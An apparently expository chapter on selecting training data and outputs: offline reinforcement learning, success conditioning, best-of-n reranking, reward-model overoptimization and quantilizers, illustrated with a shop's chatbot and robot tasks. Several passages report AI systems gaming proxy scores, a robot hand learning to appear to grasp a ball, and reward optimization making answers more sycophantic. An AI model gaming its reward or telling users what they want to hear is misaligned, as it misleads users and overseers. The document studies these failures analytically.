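One training run per subset is often too few. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimate they would have needed about 11 runs per configuration to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. Their benchmark and training method may be unusually noisy, but few selection studies report enough runs to rule out similar noise.

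The builder should compare the length, topic and style of the kept data with those of the original data. In AlpaGasus, coding examples fell from 1.4% of the dataset to 0.9%, a change the builder can find by counting examples before any training. If the kept data differ mainly in length or topic, the builder can match the random subset on that property and see whether the kept data still have an advantage. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) chooses among several responses to the same instruction. One of its controls is a randomly chosen response to each instruction, so a difference between the models can't come from a change in the mix of instructions.

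## Weighting and conditioning on reward in offline reinforcement learning

A pass/fail filter keeps or drops each attempt as a whole, but numerical rewards, if the records contain them, allow finer selection. Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn good behavior from a fixed log of situations, actions and rewards, without trying new actions. It suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where experiments are expensive or dangerous but records exist. The furniture shop can treat its chat transcripts as such a log, with the customer's star rating as the reward.

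An episode is one complete run, such as a chat, and its return is the sum of its rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The shop's log comes from its human agents' policy, and the shop wants a better policy.

### Three ways to favor rewarded actions

Top-x% cloning is filtered behavioral cloning with the return as its score. The learner adds up the rewards in each episode, keeps the x% of episodes with the highest totals, and clones them. The shop's top-tenth filter is an example, and it is biased toward customers who are easy to please.

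Advantage weighting compares the return that followed an action only with the return that usually follows the same situation. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) first trains a value function V(s), which predicts the return from situation s onward. The advantage of a recorded action is the return that followed it minus this prediction, A = R − V(s). The learner then clones every recorded action, with each action's log-probability multiplied by exp(A/β) in the training objective.

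Suppose a cheerful customer who usually gives 4.8 stars rates one reply 5, and an angry customer who usually gives 1.5 stars rates another 3. The replies' advantages are 0.2 and 1.5. With β = 1 their weights are 1.2 and 4.5, and with β = 0.5 they are 1.5 and 20. A strict filter on ratings would keep the first reply and drop the second. When Peng's group removed the value function and weighted by raw returns, performance dropped noticeably.

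The weight comes from a constrained problem: find the policy with the highest average advantage in the logged situations whose average KL divergence from the logged policy μ stays below a limit. The solution is

π(a | s) = μ(a | s) × exp(A/β) / Z(s),

which is the exponential tilt again, with a separate constant Z(s) for each situation, except that β now divides the score, so a smaller β means stronger selection. The method only approximates the solution of the full problem, because it averages over the situations that the old policy met and the new policy may meet others. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, since an occasional huge one can destabilize training.

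Return conditioning keeps the whole log and uses the return as a label, much as conditional training does with text. The model learns p(a | s, R), the probability of an action given the situation and the return that followed. At run time the builder asks for a high return. Decision Transformer, a well-known model of this type from 2021, subtracts each reward it receives from the requested total, so that its input always states how much remains to be earned. Bayes' rule gives the policy that a perfectly trained model would follow:

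p(a | s, R) = μ(a | s) × p(R | s, a) / p(R | s).

Each method therefore imitates the logged policy after multiplying its probabilities by some factor.

| Method | Factor applied to an action's probability | Stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Top-x% cloning | chance of reaching the top x% after this action, relative to the average chance in that situation | smaller x |
| Advantage weighting | exp(A/β), rescaled | smaller β |
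| Return conditioning | chance of the requested return after this action, relative to the average chance in that situation | higher requested return |

If the model fits its target exactly, an action that the logged policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however strong the selection. But if one episode in 1,000 reaches the requested return, conditioning on that return can make a rare action up to 1,000 times as likely.

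### Copying lucky bets

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how return conditioning fails when outcomes depend on chance. Their example is a one-step gambling game with three actions, which the logged policy takes equally often. One action always pays 1. The other two are bets that lose money on average, one of them 2.5 per play. The safe action accounts for two-thirds of the episodes that paid exactly 1, and this bet accounts for the other third. The bet must therefore pay 1 half of the time and lose 6 on average the other half.

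A model asked for a return of 1 copies these shares. It bets a third of the time and earns

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

on average, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data does not help, because one-third is the correct answer to the question on which the model trained, which is how often people had bet when they ended up with 1.

This is selection on noise, even though the log records every reward correctly. An episode's return is the action's average payoff plus luck, which takes the place of the scorer's error in the shrinkage formula. A high return is partly luck, which the new policy can't reproduce by copying the action.

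The other two methods can make the same mistake. In a simpler game without the second bet, a winning bet and the safe action have the same return, so a filter cannot separate them however few episodes it keeps. For advantage weighting, the value of this game is −0.75, so with β = 1 a win and a safe payoff both get a weight of 5.75, while a loss gets 0.005, and the clone still bets a third of the time.

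If the learner instead averages the returns of each action before computing the weights, the bet has an advantage of −1.75 and the safe action has an advantage of 1.75. The clone then bets only about 3% of the time and earns 0.90 on average. So averaging over outcomes before selecting protects against luck, and a smaller β can't replace this averaging.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome if and only if knowing the outcome would not help predict how the environment responds to the actions. Deterministic environments satisfy this condition, since repeating a winning sequence of actions wins again. In the gambling game, the return reveals whether the bet won, so the condition fails.

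Their remedy, ESPER, clusters the episodes before using their returns. It trains the clustering so that an episode's cluster indicates which actions the agent took but not how the environment responded. ESPER then labels each episode with the average return of its cluster and trains a return-conditioned model on these labels. The comparison below includes conservative Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action and deliberately underestimates it for actions that the log does not support. The best possible average is 1 in each game.

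| Game | Return conditioning | ESPER | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent moves | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

These are averages of only three training runs, but the gaps are mostly large. The problem had not shown up on the standard benchmarks because their simulated robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so. Customers' ratings depend partly on their mood, so the shop should expect the same problem.

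### When a value estimate beats cloning

One round of advantage weighting improves on the logged policy once. Full offline reinforcement learning also estimates the returns of the improved policy and improves it again. This lets it combine parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. If one chat has a good diagnosis followed by a useless remedy, and another has a poor diagnosis followed by a good remedy, repeated improvement can learn to combine the good diagnosis with the good remedy, whereas a filter that keeps whole chats may drop both.

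Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare guarantees for the two approaches. They assume that no episode can return more than 1, as in tasks with a single success signal at the end. They also assume that the log covers what the best policy would do. Their coefficient C* measures this as the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a situation and how often the log contains it. It equals 1 when the log comes from the best policy. For S possible situations, N recorded steps and an effective episode length of H steps, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most about

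(C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N for cloning, and

√(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N for conservative offline reinforcement learning,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term for cloning does not shrink with more data, because the clone copies the demonstrator's mistakes. With H = 100 and C* = 1.001 it stays at 0.05. Both terms for reinforcement learning vanish as the log grows, but the larger one falls only with the square root of N. On a log from the best policy, cloning therefore has the better bound, and Kumar's group prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about SH/N without further assumptions.

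One such assumption is that few situations are critical. A robot crossing a wide hall can take many directions and still arrive, whereas in a narrow doorway only a few work. A learner can use rewards to find that most actions in the hall are good enough, but a clone tries to reproduce whichever ones the expert happened to take. Reinforcement learning also has an advantage if the robot starts from different places than the expert did.

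In the same formula, keeping a tenth of the episodes for filtered cloning may lower C* by removing bad ones, but it also multiplies the second term by ten. If the demonstrations were already expert, filtering only reduces the amount of data.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning scales better with episode length, H, if it trains on noisy data that covers the best policy's path. Their bound on its shortfall grows with √H, compared with H for cloning, even when the clone trains on expert data. This result is weaker than it appears, because the parameter choice that yields √H also puts the bound above 1, and no policy can lose more than 1 under their assumption.

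The experiments are better evidence. On three simulated tasks in which a robot arm grasps objects, cloning expert data succeeded in 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of attempts. Conservative Q-learning with the same amount of noisier data, which included failed attempts, succeeded in 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4%. The researchers had to tune the method carefully, which they did without new trials in the environment. Untuned, it generally did no better than cloning expert data.

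### A benchmark comparison

A common benchmark, D4RL, contains logs from three simulated robots called hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compares methods on three logs of different quality for each robot. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Filtered cloning on the top 10% of episodes averages 74.0, return conditioning 64.6, and the paper's own reweighted version of return conditioning 76.5.

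| Method | Hopper and walker2d (six logs) | Halfcheetah (three logs) | All nine logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning | 81.7 | 58.7 | 74.0 |
| Return conditioning | 80.4 | 33.1 | 64.6 |
| Reweighted return conditioning | 85.8 | 57.9 | 76.5 |

Almost the whole gap between filtered cloning and return conditioning comes from halfcheetah. Nguyen's group conditioned every model on an expert's return, even when the log contained no return that high. Achieved returns followed the requested return up to about the best return in the log, and dropped sharply when the requested return went higher. This is extremal Goodhart, since the two were linked only within the log's range of returns. On one of the halfcheetah logs, the model scored −0.4, about as badly as a random policy.

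The figures for filtered cloning come from an earlier study by Emmons and colleagues, who tuned the requested return separately for each task when they tested return conditioning. Such tuning requires trial runs in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. The 64.6 therefore reflects performance without tuning, and the reweighted version's 2.5-point lead over filtered cloning is too small to show which is better, because the two results come from different studies.

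The reweighted version has two parts. The first samples high-return episodes more often, with a weight that falls off exponentially below the best return in the log. Another factor in the weight keeps training from depending too heavily on returns that only a few episodes reached. The second part takes the top 5% of episodes, raises their return labels to at least the highest return in the log, and trains the model to produce the recorded actions anyway. When conditioned on a return higher than any in the log, the model then performs roughly as well as the best recorded episodes.

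Reweighting alone lowered the average from 64.6 to 61.7, while training on raised labels increased it to 73.1. The main gain therefore came from limiting the damage caused by requesting too high a return. Selecting harder did not help by itself, and replacing the weights with a top-10% filter gave an even lower average of 56.5. Decision Transformer did not collapse at high requested returns, apparently because its architecture lets it ignore the return label. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the label with the state so that the model could no longer ignore it, performance also fell at high requested returns.

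### From a value estimate to a policy

Methods that estimate the return of each action still have to turn the estimates into a policy. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared advantage weighting with a policy gradient method on eight tasks, using the same trained value functions for both. The policy gradient method adjusts the policy's actions in the direction that raises their estimated value, with a cloning term to keep them close to the logged actions. The researchers tuned the strength of selection separately for each method and amount of data.

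The policy gradient method roughly matched or beat advantage weighting in 15 of 16 settings. On logs from a simulated walker that had explored at random, the policy gradient method scored 191 on average, compared with 99 for advantage weighting. Picking the best of several actions sampled from a clone reached 140. On the standard hopper log, all the differences were small.

One reason Park and colleagues suggest is that advantage weighting produces only blends of recorded actions, whereas the gradient method can go somewhat beyond them if the value function is higher there. Another is that advantage weighting never gives an action a negative weight. If each situation appears only once in the data, a flexible network can then reproduce even the bad actions, which amounts to plain cloning.

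The remaining reason is that a few recorded actions with very high weights dominate training. An action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². If advantages are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size, by the usual formula, is exp(−σ²/β²) times the size of the log. The KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). At 2 nats, the shop's 200,000 transcripts would have an effective sample size of about 3,700, while a filter with the same KL would keep 27,000. The weighting would give a higher average advantage, 2σ compared with 1.6σ, but the clone would be more likely to memorize its few influential examples.

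The gradient method scores better, but its policy can move past the recorded actions. It therefore no longer imitates a reweighted demonstrator, and it is no longer guaranteed to give unrecorded actions zero probability. In these experiments, Park's group judged the results by the same rewards that were in the log. If the rewards came from a satisfaction model that overrated odd replies, the gradient method could more easily learn to produce those replies.

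Park's group also found that policies were often already accurate in situations like those in the log and failed mostly in unfamiliar ones. On two tasks, performance generally improved when the researchers added noise to the expert's actions while collecting data, because the log then covered more situations. Filtering for high returns reduces this coverage by removing the episodes in which something went wrong.

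### What success conditioning optimizes

Success conditioning is return conditioning with only two outcomes. The learner keeps the successful episodes and trains a policy to imitate them. Many developers train language models this way, but it was unclear what the procedure maximizes. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that it exactly solves a constrained optimization problem.

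Let Q be the chance of success after taking an action in some situation, and V the average chance of success there under the logged policy. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success multiplies the action's probability by Q/V. For a single decision, the new success rate is the average of Q under the new policy, so the relative improvement is

average of (Q/V) × (Q/V) − 1 = variance of Q/V,

where the averages are over the logged policy's actions and the average of Q/V is 1. The variance of Q/V has two other meanings. It is the χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence) of the new policy from the old, a measure of distance that averages the squared relative changes in probability. It also measures how much the choice of action affects success, which Russo calls action-influence. So the improvement, the size of the change and the action-influence are all the same number.

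Suppose that when a parcel is late, a refund solves the customer's problem 90% of the time and a replacement 60%. The agents offer refunds in 30% of chats, so their success rate is 69%. A policy cloned from the successful chats offers refunds 39% of the time and succeeds in 71.7% of chats. The relative improvement, the χ² divergence and the action-influence are all 0.04. Always offering a refund would succeed 90% of the time.

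In episodes with several steps, the same equalities hold in each situation for the relative advantage, and the true success rate rises by at least that much. Russo proves that no policy with an equal or smaller average χ² divergence, weighted by how often successful episodes visit each situation, has a higher first-order improvement. Advantage weighting uses the same kind of limit, with KL in place of χ², but here the action-influence in the log determines the limit's size, rather than the builder's choice.

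Russo calls the method conservative for two reasons. First, the policy changes only as much as it improves, so when the method fails, the policy hardly changes. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the log contains both equally often, cloning the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the available gain. Second, the χ² limit restricts actions that are rare in the log much more than a KL limit does. With a limit of 1 in either measure, an action that the old policy takes once in 10,000 times can rise to about 1% under χ² and about 16% under KL.

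The theorem describes a perfectly fitted model, and fitting errors can outweigh the method's gains. For text generation, Russo shows that a model whose loss per reply exceeds the minimum by Δ has a success rate within √(Δ/2) of the ideal model's. An excess of 0.02 nats could therefore change the success rate by as much as ten percentage points. Without running new trials, a builder can check how far the policy has moved by comparing the old and new models' probabilities on the successful training episodes. For an exact fit, this comparison also gives the size of the improvement. Russo leaves open how well the check works in real training.

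The guarantee also covers only the chance of success as the builder defines it. In the gambling game, with success defined as a payoff of 1 and only the safe action and one bet available, conditioning raises the success rate from 75% to 83%. The average payoff rises from −0.75 to −0.17, still far below the 1 that the safe action pays.

### Raising the threshold

When rewards vary in size, builders often count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold, which is top-x% cloning under another name. Russo treats the threshold as a proxy for the true return. Compared with conditioning on the true goal, the improvement in a given situation changes by the factor

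√(proxy's action-influence / true action-influence) × correlation,

where the correlation is between the advantages of actions under the proxy and under the true goal. A higher threshold can increase the improvement by separating good actions from mediocre ones more sharply. If the correlation turns negative, selection does harm.

Russo's example has 100 actions, taken equally often. One action reliably returns about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their returns are mostly close to 0 or 1. The table shows the results when all 99 have the same spread, whereas Russo let the spread vary.

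| Episodes cloned | Share of log kept | How often the clone takes the best action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Return above 0.8 | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Return above 0.99 | 6% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The lower threshold helps because the best action usually returns more than 0.8 and the others usually don't. But the volatile actions exceed 0.99 about four times as often as the reliable one, so a clone of only the episodes above 0.99 does worse than the log. This would happen even with correct rewards and an infinitely large log. Cloning the top 30% of episodes works better than cloning the top 6% because the very highest returns come from volatile actions.

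Russo also describes a safe alternative for returns between 0 and 1. This method marks each episode as a success with probability equal to its return, then clones the successes. The average of these labels equals the average return, so the guarantee of improvement applies to the return itself. In the example, this raises the average return from 0.504 to 0.507. The gain is smaller than with the threshold of 0.8, but it does not depend on choosing a threshold well.

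## Choosing among samples at run time

Filtering, weighting and conditioning change what a model learns, whereas best-of-n sampling does not change the trained model and instead selects among its samples each time someone uses it. The method needs only samples and a scorer, so the furniture shop could use it even with a clone that is rented from another company and that the shop cannot retrain.

### What a builder has to set

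The sampling temperature T determines how much the draws differ. At each step, the clone gives every possible next token a probability. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the draws follow the probabilities the clone learned. Near T = 0, they are almost identical, so the scorer has little to choose between.

Higher temperatures add variety, but they also make rare mistakes more common before scoring. Suppose one word decides whether the clone promises a refund without looking up the order, and the clone picks that word 1% of the time at T = 1. The chance that 16 draws include such a promise is then 15%. At T = 1.5 the clone picks the word about 4.5% of the time, and the chance rises to 52%. At T = 0.5 the chance falls to about 0.2%. The n-fold cap on how much selection can raise a reply's probability is therefore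 relative to the clone at the chosen temperature, whose replies may already differ noticeably from the agents'.

The builder also decides how much text to select at once. The shop could draw 16 versions of the first sentence, keep the best, and continue from there, instead of comparing whole replies. Either way, a ten-sentence reply requires generating 160 sentences. But ten selections can add up to ten times the KL divergence of one, just as they do over a chat with ten replies. Selecting sentence by sentence also requires a scorer that can judge unfinished replies, and the satisfaction model was trained only on finished ones.

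Going from 16 draws to 64 quadruples the shop's computing bill for every message but adds only 1.34 nats. The shop can run the draws in parallel to save time, but the customer can't watch the reply appear word by word, because the shop can't choose a reply until all of them are finished.

OpenAI describes a way to test many values of n with one pool of samples. Suppose people have judged the quality of five replies to the same message, and the goal is to estimate the average quality of best-of-3. The five replies form ten possible groups of three. The reply with the highest score wins in six of the groups, the next in three, and the one after that in one. The estimate is therefore the average of their qualities, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a pool of N replies, the top-scoring one has a weight of n/N, so when n is close to N the estimate for a message depends almost entirely on a single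 reply.

### A reward model in place of people

Finding out where selection stops helping requires a very large number of quality judgments, which are expensive if people make them. Gao and colleagues therefore treated the scores of a reward model as true quality. This model, which they called the gold model, had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on people's preferences for its InstructGPT models.

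Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner. They trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Their training data showed only which answer in each pair had won, as it does when people make the comparisons. The answers came from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, and most experiments used one with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n and checked its gold score. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that unselected answers averaged 0 and the variance was 1.

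With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. Early on, quality rises by about α for each unit of d. The term with β grows with the square of d and eventually outweighs the gain.

The gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. It falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence. The table applies this to a case where quality peaks at 3 nats.

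| Draws n | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 77% |
| 11 | 1.49 | 91% |
| 54 | 3 | 100% |
| 1,100 | 6 | 83% |
| 440,000 | 12 | 0% |

The first five draws provide more than three-quarters of the possible gain. The fitted curve is also flat around its peak, so a builder who uses 20 times too many draws loses only about a sixth of the gain. In the example of the ruinous reply, quality also peaked at about 40 draws but fell below that of an unselected reply at around 350. The fitted curve would take well over 100,000 draws to fall that far. But it describes averages over many prompts for scorers without such an extreme defect, and a builder can't assume that a new scorer has none.

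Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws, and its predictions held up. This test is less demanding than the 60-fold increase in draws suggests, because d grew by only about 30%. The proxy's own scores rose roughly linearly with d, but no simple formula fitted them well.

Independent, normally distributed error would slow the gains but never reverse them, so Gao and colleagues attribute the downward bend, and therefore β, mainly to extremal Goodhart. They attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy's score to regressional Goodhart. They based this interpretation on the curve's shape and did not test it separately.

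### Bigger proxies, more comparisons and stronger optimizers

Larger proxies gave better results. Both constants changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β fell as the proxy grew. If a better proxy halved β and left α unchanged, the peak gain would double and the peak would occur at four times the KL divergence. A peak at 54 draws would move to 440,000, so compute would limit n before overoptimization did.

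More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Repeating passes over the same data helped much less than adding data. A proxy that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with equal loss on the held-out comparisons withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. If that is right, a builder can use this loss to compare proxies before running any selection.

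The size of the model that writes the answers mattered less, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from selection. The larger model did not seem to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner, since the gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

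Gao and colleagues also optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning. The gold scores then followed

R = d(α − β ln d),

with its own constants. Under this formula the gain is gone at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n both to reach the peak and to pass it, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. OpenAI reports typically reaching about 10 nats this way, on tasks such as summarization, before true quality began to fall.

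The two methods look more alike when optimization is measured by the proxy score instead of KL divergence. At first, reinforcement learning had to raise the proxy score more than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

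### What a synthetic judge cannot show

The gold model is also a reward model and has its own faults. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was a sponge, which is correct. The highest-scoring of 100 was a tornado, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 was a pothole.

| Draws | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
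|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

In the experiment, "true quality" meant the gold model's score, and the gold model rated the pothole above the sponge. By that measure, selection with 30,000 draws found the better answer, though a person would probably disagree. This example is weak evidence about the shape of the curves, because Gao and colleagues fitted them to averages, which are less noisy than single questions.

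Replacing people with a reward model removes the difference between what people pick and what they want. A labeler may choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The gold model's preferences would include such an error, so the experiment would count it as quality. The proxies and the gold model also share an architecture, and if they tend to make the same mistakes, selection on the proxy will look safer than it would with human judges. The gold model's preferences were perfectly consistent, while people disagree with each other and with themselves. Most of these differences suggest that selection based on real human preferences could go wrong earlier than the curves indicate.

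People's own preferences contain errors, such as a liking for sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used best-of-n sampling, among other methods, and found that people and reward models both sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. They also found that optimizing against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful and more sycophantic. A gold model trained on such preferences would reward that change.

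People judged the answers of WebGPT, a 2021 version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering. OpenAI reports that even best-of-4 significantly increased how often people preferred its answers, and that best-of-64 outperformed a version trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests that this was partly because the best-of-64 system could visit many more websites, since each attempt ran its own search. The result therefore combines the effects of selection and extra research, and it doesn't show that reranking 64 answers written from the same sources would help as much.

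Neither WebGPT result shows a decline, though Gao and colleagues mention that the WebGPT setting gave curves that looked similar to their main ones.

### Choosing a robot's next movement

Robot builders use best-of-n to choose physical actions. The base model is usually trained to imitate human demonstrations. It receives camera images or measurements of the scene, often with a written instruction, and outputs a chunk, which is a short sequence of movements. The system samples several chunks, and a network called a critic predicts how well the task will go after each one. The robot carries out the chunk with the best prediction, and the procedure repeats many times in each attempt at the task.

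Two studies from 2026 report very different results. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n as a baseline for their method of steering a robot with a critic. They ran best-of-n on MolmoAct2, a 5.5-billion-parameter robot model, in four sets of simulated tasks. The table gives the success rate and the critic's predicted advantage, which is the chosen chunk's score minus the average score of all candidates.

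| Task set | No selection | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Predicted advantage, from 4 to 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| Object | 83.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Spatial | 75.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.11 to 0.17 |

The critic predicted larger gains with every increase in n, but the robot went from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization. They trained the critic on a limited number of the robot's own attempts, so it is reliable only for movements that were common in those attempts. With more samples, the highest-scoring one is more likely to be an unusual movement that the critic overrates. They checked for simpler causes, such as ranking the candidates in the wrong order, and ruled them out.

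In the standard version of these tasks, without the changes that make the others harder, best-of-4 cut success from 97.2% to 8.2%. Most of the damage must have built up over many chunks. Suppose each of the original failures, 2.8% of attempts, came from one disastrous chunk. Best-of-4 can make any chunk at most four times as likely, so such failures could rise to only about 11% of attempts, far below the observed 92%. A slightly odd movement does little harm if the next one is an ordinary draw from the clone, but the critic kept choosing odd ones, and the robot drifted into positions where neither the clone nor the critic had much training data.

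The same procedure did almost no harm to two other robot models, changing their success rates by between −0.4 and +1.6 percentage points. Even these small gains are overstated, because Kim and colleagues chose n separately for each task set by its success rate on those same tasks.

Best-of-n did much better than a distilled policy in *Generative Value Classifier* (Swerdlow, Dong and Finn, 2026), a paper on a new kind of critic. The paper's system normally picks the best of 4 or 8 draws. The distilled policy is a separate network that learns to output high-scoring actions directly by following the critic's gradient, while a penalty keeps it close to the clone.

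The hardest robot task was Tool Hang, in which a simulated arm inserts a hook into a base and then hangs a wrench on it. Best-of-n succeeded in 91% of attempts, while the distilled policy stayed near zero at every penalty strength the researchers tried. On an easier task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, both reached about 96%, but the distilled policy learned more slowly. On a set of puzzles, the distilled policy peaked at about 30% and then declined, while best-of-n improved throughout and reached 40%. Swerdlow and colleagues attribute these differences to the fact that best-of-n considers only actions the clone produces, whereas the critic's errors can lead the distilled policy to actions that appear in no demonstration.

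### Why the robot results differ

Kim and colleagues compared best-of-n with the clone without selection, while Swerdlow and colleagues compared it with another way of using a critic. Best-of-n could beat a distilled policy and still be worse than no selection. Its 91% success rate on Tool Hang nevertheless shows that it can work well.

The amount of selection doesn't explain the difference either. Best-of-4 adds at most 0.64 nats per chunk, or 12.7 nats over an attempt of 20 chunks. On Tool Hang, Swerdlow and colleagues used best-of-8 with shorter chunks, which adds at most 1.20 nats per chunk.

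The critics are a more likely cause. Kim and colleagues trained theirs to predict what happens when the clone keeps acting without selection, and then froze it. Once the critic started choosing the movements, the robot no longer acted as the clone would, and nothing corrected the critic's mistakes. Swerdlow and colleagues trained their critic to predict what happens when best-of-n chooses the next action too. On Tool Hang and the nut task, the robot also tried the selected movements during training, and the results went back into the critic's data. If the critic overrated an unusual movement, the robot soon tried it and failed, and the critic's next update could lower the score.

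Two other experiments by Swerdlow and colleagues support this explanation. In one, they removed the part of the training that ties the critic's average prediction to its target, and success with best-of-n stayed below 10% on Tool Hang, the nut task and one of the puzzles. In the other, they trained on a fixed log and then let the robot practice, which raised average success over six tasks from 67% to 99%. Practice also gave the system more training and new actions for the clone to learn from, so the improvement isn't due to the critic alone.

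The critic's input may also matter. Kim and colleagues' critics work from camera images. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, a paper on fine-tuning robot policies with reinforcement learning, compared critics that received images with critics that received exact measurements of the scene. Training worked when the critic received measurements and failed when it received images, even when the policy itself had the measurements. They suspect that an image-based critic is less accurate and therefore easier to exploit. Image input can't fully explain the collapse, because image-based critics did little harm to Kim and colleagues' other two robot models.

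Patil and colleagues also found that best-of-n only marginally improves a policy already tuned by reinforcement learning against the same critic. Such a policy already favors movements the critic rates highly, so its samples tend to get similar ratings. They recommend leaving out best-of-n when computing time is short. On Kim and colleagues' real robot, generating one chunk takes about 0.64 seconds, and the robot requests a new one every half second. Drawing 16 candidates one after another would take about ten seconds.

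## Whether selected behavior is still human-like

Best-of-n returns only outputs that the imitation model produced, which is a reason to call them human-like. "Human-like" can mean that a person could have produced the output, that people would produce it as often as best-of-n does, or that the behavior resembles a person's from start to finish.

Selection can't add a reply that the clone would never write, so if the clone is accurate, some human agent might have written anything the reranker sends. But selection does change how often each kind of reply is sent, even with two samples. If the clone answers a complaint in ten equally common ways, and the satisfaction model always ranks them in the same order, best-of-2 sends the top-ranked kind 19% of the time and the bottom-ranked kind 1% of the time. Best-of-16 sends the top-ranked kind 81% of the time. A manager who reads a hundred of these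 replies will see that most of the variety has gone, though a customer who gets one will notice nothing odd.

A sequence of actions can become strange even when each step looks ordinary, and the usual safety argument for mild selection doesn't cover this case well.

### Quantilizers and the cap on rare outputs

That argument comes from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal, the quantilizer, which ranks the possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution (the top tenth if q = 0.1). The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them.

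This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) a cost that the score leaves out and that is never negative. Then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base.

A 0.01-quantilizer therefore causes at most 100 times as much hidden harm as the base distribution, on average. This bound holds even if the builder doesn't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

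Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better trade-off between score and the guaranteed limit on harm. If a rule makes even one action more than 1/q times as likely, all of the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the rule would then exceed the limit. Any rule with the same guarantee must therefore cap the increase for every action at 1/q. Among such rules, the one with the highest average score raises the probabilities of the top-scoring actions to the cap and drops all other actions.

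Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the clone. If the clone gives an output a probability of one in a million, best-of-n returns it with a probability of at most n in a million, even if the satisfaction model scores it above everything else. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times the clone's. A commenter on the forum post *Explained Simply* recommends best-of-n as a simpler rule that is almost as good as a quantilizer.

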